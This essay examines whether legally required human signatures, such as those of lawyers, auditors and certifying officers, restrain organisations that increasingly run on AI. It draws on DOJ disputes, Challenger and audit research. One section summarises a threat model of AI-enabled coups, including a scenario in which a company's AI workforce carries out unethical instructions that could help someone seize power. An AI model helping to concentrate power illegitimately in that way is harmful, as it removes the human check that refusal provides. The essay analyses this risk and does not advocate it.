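# Legally required human sign-off as a check on organisations that run on AI

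## What is a legally required sign-off, and why might it restrain an organisation?

*Rule 11 Signature Requirement* (Richmond, 2025) quotes the rule for United States federal courts that at least one attorney of record must sign every pleading, written motion and other paper in the attorney's own name, and a party without a lawyer must sign personally. If the signature is missing and nobody promptly supplies it after a warning, the court must strike the paper, which then has no effect, however good its argument. In *Bastani v. Afge*, the plaintiffs' lawyers filed an unsigned complaint in November 2020, received a notice from the clerk's office, filed another unsigned copy the next day and received a second notice. More than five months later they had still not filed a signed copy, and the court cited its duty to strike. Minnesota's state courts have a rule with almost the same wording (Minnesota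 Legislature, *Rule 11. Signing of Pleadings, Motions, and Other Documents*).

Other professions have comparable signatures. An auditor signs an opinion on a company's accounts, an engineer seals the drawings for a bridge, and a chief executive certifies the annual report. Each holds a sign-off role, a position whose holder (the signer) must by law personally approve or attest something before it has legal effect. To attest is to state formally, under penalty, that something is true or that one has checked it.

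A sign-off role has four parts. The first is a reserved act, which the law allows only a licensed or named person to perform. The second is a person who qualifies, by having a licence or holding a particular office. The third is the signer's personal liability for what they sign. The fourth is a legal consequence for a missing or false signature, as when a judge strikes an unsigned complaint.

An older version of Rule 11 required courts to sanction "the person who signed" a document. In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), the Supreme Court held that a judge could sanction only the individual signer, not the signer's law firm, because the rule gave the signer a responsibility that the signer could not delegate. A 1993 amendment made the firm normally answerable too.

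Many approvals inside organisations resemble a sign-off but are not required by law. A software company may forbid its engineers to release code until a colleague has approved it. The company made that rule and can drop it, but it cannot drop the rule on who certifies its accounts. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India*, a 2026 paper on jobs and automation, finds that AI can draft the numbers for an audit, but under the rules of the Indian accountancy institute only a human chartered accountant can certify the statements. The paper compares this with Indian motor law, which in effect rules out fully driverless cars because it expects a human driver in control. Driving is not a sign-off role, since it involves no signature, but the law reserves it to people in much the same way.

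In United States law, five sign-off roles look roughly as follows. Details vary between states, most of all for engineers and physicians.

| Signer | What the signer signs | Who can take away the right to sign | What fails without the signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | The opinion on a company's financial statements | The state accountancy board; for listed companies also the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the audit regulator, the PCAOB | The annual report falls short of SEC requirements |
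| Engineer | Drawings and calculations, usually with a seal | The state licensing board | The building department refuses the permit |
| Lawyer | Complaints, motions and other court papers | The state's highest court, through bar discipline; a federal court, for practice before it | The court strikes the paper |
| Physician | A health insurer's adverse determination, that is, its decision that care is not medically necessary and that it will not pay | The state medical board | Where the law reserves the decision to a clinician, the denial breaches that law and the patient or regulator can challenge it |
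| Certifying officer | The chief executive's or finance chief's certification of quarterly and annual reports | The company's board, by dismissal; a court or the SEC, by barring the person from serving as an officer | The report is incomplete |

Auditors, engineers, lawyers and physicians all get their right to sign from a body outside the organisation that pays them. An employer can dismiss an engineer who refuses to seal a drawing, but it cannot cancel her licence, and she can use it elsewhere. The certifying officer has no such licence, and the board can remove the officer from the role. The physician's sign-off has a different weakness, because an insurer can send out an improper denial, which takes full effect if the patient never appeals. The auditor's case is also complicated, because American audit opinions carry the firm's name, and the partner in charge is named in a separate public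 filing.

### Error-catching and refusal

A signer can catch honest mistakes before the work goes out (error-catching) and can decline to approve something they believe to be unlawful, false or dangerous (refusal). Rule 11 combines both in a single signature. According to the summary in Florida Justice's *Fed. R. Civ. P. 11*, a lawyer who signs certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that the legal contentions have a proper basis and that the filing has no improper purpose.

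Suppose a lawyer checks a draft motion and finds that a higher court has overturned one of the decisions it relies on. She removes the citation, repairs the argument and signs, and the client is grateful that she caught the error. Now suppose the draft is sound, but the client mentions that he has little interest in winning and wants to run up the other side's legal costs until his opponent gives in. The lawyer has no mistake to correct and can only decline to sign, which the client won't welcome.

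Catching errors and refusing to sign require different conditions. An organisation generally wants its errors caught, so it has some reason to give the signer time and information, and one can measure the result by counting the errors that get through. Software may prove better than people at catching errors. Refusing goes against what somebody in the organisation wants, and it depends on whether the signer can bear the consequences and whether her refusal has any effect. It is also much harder to measure, because a signer who has never refused anything may be pliable, or may be so well known for firmness that nobody brings her a dishonest document.

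A signer has to notice that something is wrong before she can refuse, and this usually takes the same close reading that catches errors. Even a brave engineer will seal a dangerous design as readily as a safe one if she cannot follow the calculations.

### The argument from many hands

The interest in refusal comes from a broader argument about power in *AI-Enabled Coups*, an April 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The report starts from the observation that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers. This dependence spreads power through a society, because some of those people will not carry out orders they think illegal or wrong. The report calls this reluctance a crucial check on power throughout history. If a leader could replace these people with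 AI systems loyal to him alone, he would no longer need their consent.

People can also restrain a leader without refusing outright. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson pointed out that a head of state who is gathering power has to keep a coalition together, and so has to find justifications that its members can accept. The leader therefore gives up some plans before anyone has to refuse them. Davidson also mentioned a military government in Ghana that handed power back to a more democratic one because dissatisfaction was so widespread. The country could not function well without the cooperation of the rest of society.

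Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, makes the same argument in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the document that describes how it wants Claude to behave. The document says that illegitimate seizures of power have needed "many hands", and that advanced AI could make those hands unnecessary. Its examples include a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters and an employee who refuses to break antitrust law. The second example extends the argument from states to ordinary companies.

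The need for human helpers has always been a weaker check in business than the military examples suggest. A company that wants to overstate its revenue needs far fewer helpers than a general who wants to take a capital city, and many frauds have found all the helpers they needed. Davidson and his co-authors were writing about coups, and about AI that surpasses the best human experts in the relevant fields, which they said was well beyond the systems of early 2025. Still, one scenario in the Forethought report takes place inside a company. A leading AI developer replaces its senior engineers with a system that will follow any legal instruction. Some of the engineers ask for further ethical limits, but management persuades the company that these would reduce productivity too much. The system then carries out instructions that are unethical but legal, including some that could later help someone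 take power.

AI workers could refuse too, but their developer decides what they will refuse. A human signer's authority to withhold a signature comes from the law, so her employer cannot train it out of her. Davidson and his co-authors do not expect AI systems to be slavishly obedient by default, and they recommend that developers train them to refuse help with a coup. Anthropic asks Claude to think of itself as one of the many hands and to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the *California Law Review*, likens this to the conscientious objection that society allows to soldiers, doctors and pharmacists. Such refusal would be a real safeguard where it worked, but a leader who wants an obedient workforce has every reason to look for a different model or press for a different design.

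A signature also differs from the older check in how many people it takes. Ordinary non-cooperation works when enough people refuse together, and they may find it hard to know whether others will. In the AXRP interview, Davidson drew on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which explains military coups largely through expectations. Soldiers want to end up on the winning side, so each acts on what he thinks the others will do, and a minority can win by making its victory look settled. One soldier's private disapproval doesn't change the outcome. With a sign-off role, the law makes the act depend on one identifiable person, who can refuse without waiting for others to do the same. This makes sign-off appealing as a check, though a weak one if the organisation can simply find another person to sign.

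### Why the signers would be among the last

If a company that employs people at every stage wants to overstate its revenue, a salesperson has to backdate a contract, a clerk has to book it, a controller has to let it through the monthly close, and someone in the legal department has to leave it alone. The finance chief then has to certify the report, and an outside auditor has to sign off on it. If AI systems take over the sales records, bookkeeping and contract review, the clerk and the controller, whom the company was never legally required to keep, are gone, but the law still requires it to have the finance chief and the auditor.

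Labour economists have begun trying to measure this kind of legal protection. In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, as revised in November 2026, Dominski, Boes and Lee (2025) split nearly 20,000 occupational tasks into smaller pieces. Preparing a tax return, for example, breaks down into gathering documents, computing the income, entering the data, reviewing the return, talking to the client and authorising the return for submission. They had three language models rate what AI could do with each piece. One question was whether a person keeps an advantage because the work calls for physical presence, interpersonal trust, institutional or legal authority, or tacit expert judgment. Better models and robots may erode the advantages of presence and judgment, and perhaps of trust, but legal authority remains with people until legislators or regulators move it, however capable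 the software becomes.

AI is quickly becoming able to do more of the work around these protected steps. On the 100-point scale that Dominski and colleagues use, the average occupation's exposure to AI rose from about 12 before generative AI to 45 with AI agents. That scale measures what the technology could do, and companies have not yet acted on all of it. Over three years, total employment did not fall measurably in the occupations whose exposure rose more, though the number of workers under 30 did. Most of the workers are therefore still there, and for most organisations, having few people left besides the signers is a forecast.

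Some firms are closer to running on AI than others. Anthropic reported in its October 2026 prospectus that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September (reported in Montoro, 2026, *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*). The average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, and engineers increasingly "direct and review" Claude's work instead of writing line by line. The prospectus does not define a contribution, and code is only part of what the company does. Even so, engineers there have largely moved from making the product to approving it, and American law generally does not require a licensed person to approve software.

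The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that nobody may sell the shares until the registration takes effect. Under the Securities Act of 1933, the company's chief executive, its senior finance officers and a majority of its directors must sign a registration statement, and investors can sue the people who signed if it contains a material falsehood. The offering would still need these signatures even if Claude wrote all of the company's code.

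There are two opposing views of how well required signatures will restrain an organisation as AI replaces its other staff. One is that signers will still be able to refuse, and that this will matter more as other people leave. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* leans towards this view, suggesting that explicit human approval points may matter more in regulated settings as AI moves from making single decisions to running whole workflows. A signer who is one of the few people still required has more leverage than one among hundreds, provided she knows what she is signing.

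The other expectation is that she will not know. In *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of AI at work, workers whose tasks an AI system coordinated said its outputs were presumed correct. One recalled that when staff departed from the system, someone came round to check and nag. The same worker missed the contact with managers and colleagues, whom staff used to ask when an instruction looked odd. These workers held no sign-off roles, but a signer with an AI-generated file and nobody to ask about it would be in much the same position. Her signature would be a rubber stamp, a sign-off by someone without the knowledge or time to form a judgment, and she would still be liable for it.

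## When does a refusal to sign stop the act?

A refusal to sign stops an act if the person who wants it done needs the signature and cannot get it from someone else. For that to hold, the signature has to be required by law, not just by a company rule. Only a few other people can be eligible to sign, because with a long list it is easier to find someone else after one signer refuses. The person giving the order should not control both the signer's job and her licence, so that she can lose at most one of them by refusing. And somebody outside the organisation, such as a judge or a regulator, has to treat the act as invalid without the signature.

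Most sign-off roles meet some of these conditions and fail others. A court will strike an unsigned complaint, but any lawyer admitted to that court can sign it, so a client whose lawyer refuses can look for another. A listed company has only one auditor at a time, but it can change auditors after a dispute. Two recent conflicts inside the United States Department of Justice show what happens when a leader tries to exploit such weaknesses, and the letters and orders from both are public.

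### The order to drop the case against Eric Adams

In September 2024 a federal grand jury indicted Eric Adams, then mayor of New York, on corruption and campaign finance charges. On 10 February 2025 Emil Bove, the acting deputy attorney general, ordered Danielle Sassoon, the acting chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan, to ask the court to dismiss the case "without prejudice", which would let the government bring the charges again. Bove said that the prosecution kept Adams from helping to enforce immigration law and that the political ambitions of Sassoon's predecessor had tainted the case, but he did not argue that the evidence was weak.

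Sassoon told Attorney General Pam Bondi in a letter of 12 February (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, 2025) that she knew of no good-faith argument for the dismissal, so she could not make one to a judge without breaching her duty of candour under New York's professional rules for lawyers. She objected in particular that the government could revive the charges if the mayor's help proved disappointing. She also wrote that at a meeting on 31 January Adams's lawyers had urged what amounted to a quid pro quo, and that Bove had rebuked a member of her team for taking notes and ordered the notes collected. She asked for a meeting with Bondi and offered to resign if Bondi would neither meet her nor reconsider.

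She resigned by email the next afternoon. In a reply signed by Bove, the U.S. Department of Justice (2025) accepted her resignation, put two prosecutors on paid leave, announced investigations of all three and moved the case to Washington. Bove denied any quid pro quo, and said he had questioned the note-taking during a conversation about leaks. He also quoted a memorandum Bondi had issued a week earlier, under which a lawyer who "declines to sign a brief" because of personal political views or judgments would face discipline and possibly dismissal.

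Bove's main argument applies to every sign-off role. He wrote that Sassoon could not substitute her own policy judgment for that of an elected president and a Senate-confirmed attorney general. A signer who vetoes whatever she dislikes does take over a decision that belongs to someone else. But Sassoon's claim was narrower. She relied on a duty that binds any lawyer who addresses a court, regardless of who won the election.

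Hagan Scotten, one of the two prosecutors on leave, then resigned as well. He wrote to Bove that Sassoon had never asked him to file the motion, so he had never had the chance to refuse, but that he agreed with her. He expected Bove to find somebody who was "enough of a fool, or enough of a coward" to file it.

Bove got the motion signed in about a day. Georgetown Law's *It Was Never Going to Be Me* (2025), which draws on reporting by the *New York Times*, describes how he turned to the Public Integrity Section, the department's unit for corruption cases. Five of its lawyers, including the two who led it, resigned rather than sign. On the morning of 14 February, Bove summoned the others and told them that two of them had to sign within an hour or he would fire the whole unit. After thirty minutes a veteran prosecutor, Ed Sullivan, volunteered, reportedly to protect his colleagues and their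 other cases. Antoinette Bacon, another experienced prosecutor, signed with him.

Sullivan and Bacon signed a cautiously drafted motion. As Georgetown Law notes, it attributes each of its claims to a determination by the department's leadership, so they assert very little themselves, perhaps to avoid breaching the duty of candour that Sassoon had cited. Bove added his own signature by hand. He had already told Sassoon that the attorney general, as well as local prosecutors, has the power to seek a dismissal, and that the attorney general had authorised him to act. If he was right, he could probably have filed the motion alone, and the purpose of the ultimatum was to get career prosecutors' names on it.

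The government still needed a judge's permission to drop the case. On 2 April 2025 Judge Dale Ho dismissed it, but "with prejudice", which meant that no prosecutor could revive it and the department lost its hold over Adams. "Everything here smacks of a bargain," he wrote, the Associated Press (2025) reported. According to the summary in NACDL's *United States v. Adams*, an entry in a case tracker for defence lawyers, Ho accepted that he could not force the government to prosecute. But he would not let it keep the option of reviving the charges, because the mayor's freedom would then appear to depend on how well he served the administration's immigration priorities.

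A signature requirement was bound to be a poor defence against Bove's order to abandon a case. Withholding a signature can stop an organisation from doing something new, but it can't make the organisation continue something it wants to drop. A case needs willing prosecutors every day until the verdict, so even if everyone in the unit had refused to sign, the department could have left the trial without staff.

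### The arithmetic of substitution

Suppose *n* people are eligible to sign, each would refuse with probability *r*, independently of the others, and the leader can keep asking until somebody agrees. The act is blocked only if everyone refuses, which happens with probability *rⁿ*. If *r* = 0.9, the chance of blocking the act is 90% with one eligible signer, about 35% with ten, and about 0.5% with fifty. For fifty eligible signers to have a 90% chance of blocking it, each would have to refuse with probability of about 0.998.

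The middle column of the table shows what happens if threats cut *r* to 0.7. In the last column, the average stays at 0.9 but the signers share a professional norm.

| Eligible signers | Each refuses with probability 0.9 | Threats lower this to 0.7 | Average of 0.9, with a shared norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| 50 | 0.005 | almost 0 | 0.48 |

These figures are illustrations, since nobody has measured *r* for any profession. In the last column, four out of five improper orders are assumed to be so plainly wrong that each signer refuses with probability 0.99. The fifth is murky, and each signer refuses it with probability only 0.54. Ten signers then stop a plainly wrong order about 90% of the time and a murky one about 0.2% of the time. A shared norm therefore helps a great deal against wrongdoing that a profession has learned to recognise,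 but little against anything new or disguised.

Threats can lower *r* considerably. Bove's ultimatum made the whole unit bear the consequences of a refusal, so a prosecutor who cared about her colleagues had a decent reason to sign. The one-hour limit also left very little time to take advice or find out what the others intended.

Public resignations have mixed effects. Sassoon's and Scotten's letters gave the remaining prosecutors legal arguments and made signing more embarrassing, which should have raised *r*. But each resignation also removed one of the firmest people from the pool of possible signers, and their replacements are likely to be more pliable if the leader chooses them. At least six lawyers had refused or resigned before Sullivan volunteered, a high rate of refusal that delayed the motion by a few days.

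The formula also shows why it matters whether the person giving the order is eligible to sign. If he is, his own *r* is zero, so the whole product is zero, however brave everyone else is. On Bove's reading of the rules, he was eligible.

A refusal may not stop the act if even one other person can sign instead. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch *Challenger* the next morning. They feared that the cold would stiffen the rubber rings sealing the booster joints. NASA officials challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers withdrew to confer. One of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the managers then reversed the recommendation. NASA wanted the new recommendation in writing and signed. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior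 representative at the launch site, refused to sign. Joseph Kilminster, a vice-president in Utah, signed instead and faxed it to NASA. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard.

McDonald's refusal had almost no power to stop the launch. NASA's launch procedures required the signature, so no statute reserved it to an engineer or to the person closest to the evidence. Thiokol could choose who signed, and the only body that could have rejected Kilminster's signature was NASA, the customer pressing for a launch. The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position at NASA's urging, against the views of their engineers, to accommodate a major customer.

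### When the law limits who may sign

A leader who can appoint new signers can make *n* as large as he likes and pick people with a low *r*. The law can prevent this by restricting who may hold the role and who may fill a vacancy. Two prosecutions in Virginia failed because of such a restriction.

In September 2025 Erik Siebert was the interim U.S. attorney, or chief federal prosecutor, for the Eastern District of Virginia. According to news reports cited in the district court's opinion in *United States v. James* (2025), he had told senior officials that he doubted the viability of charges against Letitia James, New York's attorney general, and James Comey, a former director of the FBI. Both were prominent opponents of President Trump. On 19 September Trump told reporters that he wanted Siebert out, and within hours Siebert told colleagues he was resigning. Trump insisted that he had fired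 Siebert. Three days later Attorney General Pam Bondi gave the post to Lindsey Halligan, a former White House aide who had never worked as a prosecutor. Halligan obtained an indictment of Comey for lying to Congress and one of James for bank fraud. She presented each case to the grand jury alone, and no other prosecutor signed either indictment.

On 24 November Judge Cameron Currie dismissed both indictments. By statute, the attorney general can fill such a vacancy for 120 days. After that, the district's judges can fill it until the Senate confirms someone. Currie held that the 120 days had started with Siebert's appointment in January and run out in May. Bondi therefore had no power to appoint Halligan, so Halligan had no power to seek an indictment.

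The department had tried to repair the defect before the ruling. On 31 October Bondi appointed Halligan to a different post, backdated to September, and retroactively approved her signature on the indictments. Currie rejected this because people cannot ratify an act they could not have authorised at the time. Otherwise, she wrote, the government could send "any private citizen off the street" to obtain an indictment and approve it later. A sign-off requirement would be a very weak check if a superior could supply the missing authority after someone complained.

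The invalid signature would probably not have been enough by itself. Currie conceded that courts often treat a faulty signature on an indictment as a technical deficiency, and she relied on Halligan also having presented the cases alone. The Congressional Research Service's *Court Says Interim U.S. Attorney was Unlawfully Appointed* (2025) contrasts her decision with one from New Jersey. An unlawfully serving U.S. attorney had also signed the indictment in that case, but the court disregarded her signature and let the case continue because she had taken no part in the investigation or the grand jury proceedings.

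Both indictments might therefore have survived if one properly appointed colleague had joined Halligan. Whether the office's career prosecutors refused to join her or she never asked them, their absence made the flaw in her appointment fatal to the indictments. Withholding cooperation is about as effective here as it can be, and it still took a good deal of luck. The defendants had strong reasons to look for a defect, good lawyers to find it and a judge with the power to act on it. A member of the public who relies on an engineer's seal or an audit opinion seldom has any of these.

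The department appealed. In her brief, Bondi called the problem at most a "paperwork mistake" that she had since "cured several times over" (Burnson (2026), *Bondi Seeks to Revive Criminal Indictments of Comey, James*). The Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit heard argument on 15 September 2026, where the department's lawyer described the defect as an "error in the title" (Naham (2026), *Appeals court mentions Judge Cannon*). Two of the three judges appeared to agree that the improper appointment doomed the cases, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Appears Split On Reviving Comey, James Indictments*. No ruling was known by early December.

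The appeal matters beyond these two defendants. Their lawyers argued that the department's reading would let a president keep loyal interim prosecutors in place indefinitely without Senate approval (Goudsward, 2026, *US appeals court to hear DOJ bid to revive cases*). There would then be no real limit on the number of substitutes available to sign. In August 2026 another appeals court held that the top federal prosecutor in northern New York was serving unlawfully when he subpoenaed James, according to CBS News' *Appeals court says federal prosecutor who subpoenaed Letitia James was unlawfully appointed*.

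### What a failed refusal still achieves

A refusal that only delays an act can still defeat it if there is a deadline. The five-year time limit for charging Comey expired on 30 September 2025, eight days after Halligan's appointment. Currie dismissed his case without prejudice, which normally allows a new indictment, but she suggested in a footnote that an invalid indictment may not suspend the time limit. As the Congressional Research Service explains, another statute gives prosecutors six months after a dismissal to seek a new indictment, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers an indictment that was void from the start. If it doesn't, the case may be over for good because nobody with proper authority would bring it before the deadline.

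Refusal can also create a public record. Bove had ordered the notes of the January meeting collected, but Sassoon described the meeting in her letter, and Bove gave his own account in his reply. After *Challenger*, McDonald, whose refusal had not saved the crew, helped investigators learn why they died by telling the presidential commission that his company, Thiokol, had at first advised against the launch. Thiokol moved him to a lesser job, then put him in charge of redesigning the booster joints after members of Congress objected.

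A judge can use the record that a refusal leaves. Ho wrote that the lawyers who "resigned rather than sign" had apparently understood the implications of the department's position very well (quoted in Talking Points Memo's *A Judge Does What He Can*). He also shared Sassoon's objection to leaving the charges hanging over the mayor. That doesn't prove the resignations changed his mind, since the motion itself was suspicious. In *United States v. Adams*, Ho began by noting that the department had justified the dismissal partly by the threat that the prosecution posed to "federal immigration initiatives and policies". Still, he had an eight-page legal analysis from Sassoon, the official who knew the case best, which he would not have had if she had signed.

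The prosecutors did not get the outcome they wanted. Sassoon was confident that Adams was guilty and had been ready to add an obstruction charge. Ho's ruling barred federal prosecutors from bringing the original charges again, which Bove's order would have allowed.

### Who controls the job and the licence

Sassoon lost her post within three days of receiving the order, but Bove had no power over her licence to practise law. A state's lawyer-discipline system protects a government lawyer who is ordered to sign, because she can tell her superior that signing would risk her career, and he can't remove that risk.

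The Justice Department has moved to weaken this protection. In March 2026 it proposed a rule on state bar complaints about its current and former lawyers' official work (Federal Register, 2026). The attorney general would have the right to review each complaint first, and would ask the state bar to suspend any investigative steps that need the lawyer's participation until the review ended. If the bar refused, the department would take "appropriate action" to prevent it from interfering. The proposal had apparently not become final by early December.

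The department defends the rule by arguing that political activists have begun to use bar complaints as a weapon, which could deter its lawyers from arguing the government's side vigorously. It adds that most state bars already wait for its internal ethics office to finish before they act, and usually take no further steps afterwards. America First Legal's *Comment Urging DOJ To Strengthen Proposed Rule* (2026) supports the aim but argues that the proposal does not go far enough. Litigators at the D.C. Bar objected that the proposal threatens the independence and impartiality of ethics enforcement. The McDade Amendment, a 1998 statute, also subjects federal prosecutors to state ethics rules "in the same manner as other attorneys in that State", which is hard to reconcile with a special first review by their employer.

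If state bars do wait in most cases, the rule would change little when a prosecutor has hidden evidence or lied to a judge against the department's wishes. It would matter most when the department ordered the conduct, because the official responsible for the order would then review the complaint about the lawyer who obeyed it. The reviewer could also be the target of a complaint. Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOJ Pushes to Sideline State Bar Ethics Investigations* (2026) reports that Bondi and members of her leadership team were facing complaints when the department published the proposal. State bars would keep the final decision over licences, but a prosecutor under pressure to sign would find it harder to say that she feared losing hers.

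On 13 May 2026 the department also sued the body that disciplines lawyers in Washington, D.C., over its attempts to penalise federal officials (De Haan 2026, *DOJ Sues DC Bar for Disciplining Officials, Cites Ed Martin Charges*). *Blanche Is Targeting the D.C. Bar to Remove Ethical Guardrails*, an analysis by the legal ethics scholar Cummings (2026), treats the suit as part of a broader campaign to disable the D.C. Bar. The attorneys general of 20 states have objected to the department's effort to halt one disciplinary case there, against the former Justice Department lawyer Jeffrey Clark, warning that it would put federal lawyers beyond the reach of local discipline (Law360, *AGs Say DOJ Suit Would 'Upend' Atty Discipline System*).

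Prosecutors' protection against dismissal is in dispute too. By statute, the government can remove an assistant U.S. attorney only for a cause related to the efficiency of the service, after notice and a chance to respond. In July 2025 the Justice Department fired Maurene Comey, a Manhattan prosecutor and James Comey's daughter, by an email that cited the president's constitutional powers. She alleges that it fired her because of her father or her perceived politics. Judge Jesse Furman wrote in *Comey v. United States Department of Justice* (2026) that the central question is whether Congress can limit such removals at all. If it cannot, a prosecutor who refuses to sign can lose her job the same day, without a hearing or a stated reason.

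## What did signature requirements achieve before AI did the work?

Few refusals are as public as Danielle Sassoon's. Signers mostly deal with routine documents. For these, a signature requirement achieves something only if it makes signers check more carefully or makes the people who prepare the documents more honest. The best measurements of these effects come from auditing, because listed companies publish their accounts and several countries have changed their rules on naming the responsible auditor, so accounts from before and after a known date can be compared.

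### Naming the audit partner

One partner of the audit firm, the engagement partner, leads the team that carries out a large audit. British law has required that partner to sign the audit report personally since financial years ending in April 2009. *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (Carcello and Li, 2013) compared British companies before and after the change, both on their own and against matched companies in the United States and elsewhere in Europe.

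Researchers cannot observe the quality of an audit directly, so they often use discretionary accruals in the company's accounts as a measure of it. A company's profit differs from the cash it took in, partly because managers have to estimate, for example, how many customers will never pay. Discretionary accruals are the part of that difference that a statistical model of the business cannot explain, and a large figure suggests that managers have been adjusting the profit. After the signature rule took effect, discretionary accruals at British companies fell by 0.041 relative to the comparison companies, in a sample of 2,104 observations. If accruals were measured as a share of assets, as is usual, the fall was about 4% of a company's assets, which is a large effect. Audit fees also rose.

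A second British study supports this. Liu (2017), in *Does the Requirement of an Engagement Partner Signature Improve Financial Analysts’ Information Environment*, compared British companies with companies in France, Germany and the Netherlands, where partners already signed. More analysts began to follow the British companies, and analysts' forecasts for them became more accurate.

The timing makes both results less certain. The first personally signed reports came out during the financial crisis, when auditors had other reasons to be careful. The comparisons with other countries correct for this only if the crisis affected auditors there similarly. A study of the Dutch signature rule found no substantial change in audit quality.

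The American audit regulator, the PCAOB, considered requiring a British-style signature in 2009. It argued that "the act of signing itself" would make partners feel more accountable. The audit firms replied that partners were already accountable enough, and that a personal signature would expose them to more lawsuits and raise fees. The regulator eventually left only the firm's name on the opinion. Since 31 January 2017, firms have had to name the partner in a separate filing on the regulator's website, Form AP, within 35 days of the opinion reaching the SEC. The large firms mostly accepted this version. KPMG told the regulator that it did not expect the form to increase partners' sense of accountability or improve audits.

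*Audit partner identification and characteristics* (Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash, 2019) found better audits, higher fees and shorter delays in the first year of Form AP. These first results seemed to prove KPMG wrong, but the study compared companies only with themselves a year earlier, so anything else that changed in 2017 could have produced the improvement.

Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, found much the same improvement in discretionary accruals when they made that simple comparison, using between 2,203 and 3,226 companies depending on the measure. They then looked at two groups of companies that the rule should not have affected. The first was 167 large companies whose audit partners had already been named in recordings or transcripts of annual meetings posted online. If being named makes a partner more careful, those partners should have been careful already,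 and audits should have improved more at the other companies. The second group had received its audit reports in the months just before the rule began.

Eight of the nine measures of audit quality showed no significant effect relative to these groups. On the ninth, companies recognised bad news in their earnings somewhat faster. Fees rose by about 4% relative to the companies that had already named their partners, but not relative to the second group. The results also rule out an effect on accruals as large as the British one. The 95% confidence interval for the first comparison ran from a fall of 0.019 to a rise of 0.014, so even the most favourable figure is less than half the British estimate. Early studies found no significant market reaction when the forms appeared, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (2024).

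The simplest explanation for the difference is that Form AP left out the signature. British partners sign the document that investors read, while American partners are named in a database that few investors open. The audit firms' lobbying supports this, since they fought hardest against the version they thought would increase partners' liability. American partners also had less room to improve. Investors can bring class actions against them, which Cunningham and colleagues note was not possible in Britain, and the PCAOB could already punish them individually. The Dutch result is harder to explain, because Dutch partners did have to sign.

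### Signing at the top of the form

The PCAOB's phrase about "the act of signing itself" reflects a broader idea that signing makes people more honest, even without a penalty, because it reminds them of their own standards. In 2012 Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar, Francesca Gino, Dan Ariely and Max Bazerman reported that people lie less if they sign a declaration of honesty at the top of a form, before filling it in, than if they sign at the bottom. Moving the signature therefore looked like a free way to strengthen the effect.

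The paper described two laboratory experiments, with 101 and 60 participants, and one field experiment. In the laboratory, people did a paid task and then reported their own scores and travel expenses on a mock tax form. Those who signed the form before filling it in exaggerated less. The field experiment used data from 13,488 policies of an American car insurer. Customers who signed at the top of the form reported driving about 10% more miles than those who signed at the bottom, apparently because they were less inclined to understate their mileage.

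Governments tried the idea, and other researchers cited the paper hundreds of times. Then *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reported six new experiments with 5,794 participants, which found no effect. One repeated the first laboratory study with 1,235 people instead of 101. The team, which included all five original authors, also noticed that the two groups' odometer readings in the insurance data had differed by about 15,000 miles before anyone signed anything, although the insurer had supposedly assigned customers to the groups at random.

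Kristal and colleagues posted the original data online, so others could examine it. In August 2021 Data Colada, a blog on research methods, published very strong evidence that somebody had fabricated the insurance data. The miles driven were spread evenly from zero to 50,000, with none above that, so as many customers drove 40,000 miles as 10,000. Customers had often rounded their earlier readings to the nearest hundred or thousand, but in the new readings round numbers were no more common than any others. A random number generator would produce both patterns, but nobody could tell from the data who had used one. The journal's retraction notice is dated 13 September 2021, according to a note by Mazar (2023), who co-wrote the retracted paper.

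The retraction leaves open whether signing is better than not signing. Kristal and colleagues tested only the position of the signature, and they knew of too few results to judge the broader question. Two experiments had found no difference between signing at the bottom and not signing. In a third, unpublished one, people who signed first cheated less than people who signed nothing. Participants in such experiments play for small sums and have no licence or career to lose, so even a clear result would be weak evidence about auditors. Lawmakers who want a signature to change behaviour would still be unwise to rely on its psychological effect alone.

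### Ten thousand documents a month

In much of the United States, a lender must go to court to take the home of a borrower who has stopped paying. To win without a trial, it files an affidavit in which an employee swears to the debt and to the documents behind it. At GMAC Mortgage, a large lender, that employee was often Jeffrey Stephan, who led a team of 14.

On 7 June 2010 Thomas Cox, a retired lawyer representing a Maine homeowner for free, questioned Stephan under oath. In the transcript, the Maine District Court's *Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan* (2010), Stephan said that he signed 6,000 to 8,000 documents a month, and might have signed 10,000 the previous December. In a working month of 160 hours, 10,000 documents would leave 58 seconds for each, even if he did nothing else. Stephan estimated that a foreclosure affidavit took him five to ten minutes. At five minutes each, 10,000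 documents would take 833 hours, which is more than the 744 hours in December.

Stephan compared the sums owed with GMAC's computer records and looked at the borrower's name. He did not read the other paragraphs and agreed that he did not know whether they were true. The affidavit in the Maine case stated that a true copy of the loan note was attached, but he never checked attachments. He did not appear before the notary who certified his signature.

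His pay did not depend on how many documents he signed, and he believed he was following company procedure. He relied on the outside lawyers who drafted the affidavits to make them accurate. The lawyers then filed them in court as GMAC's own sworn evidence, so each side could assume the other had checked them.

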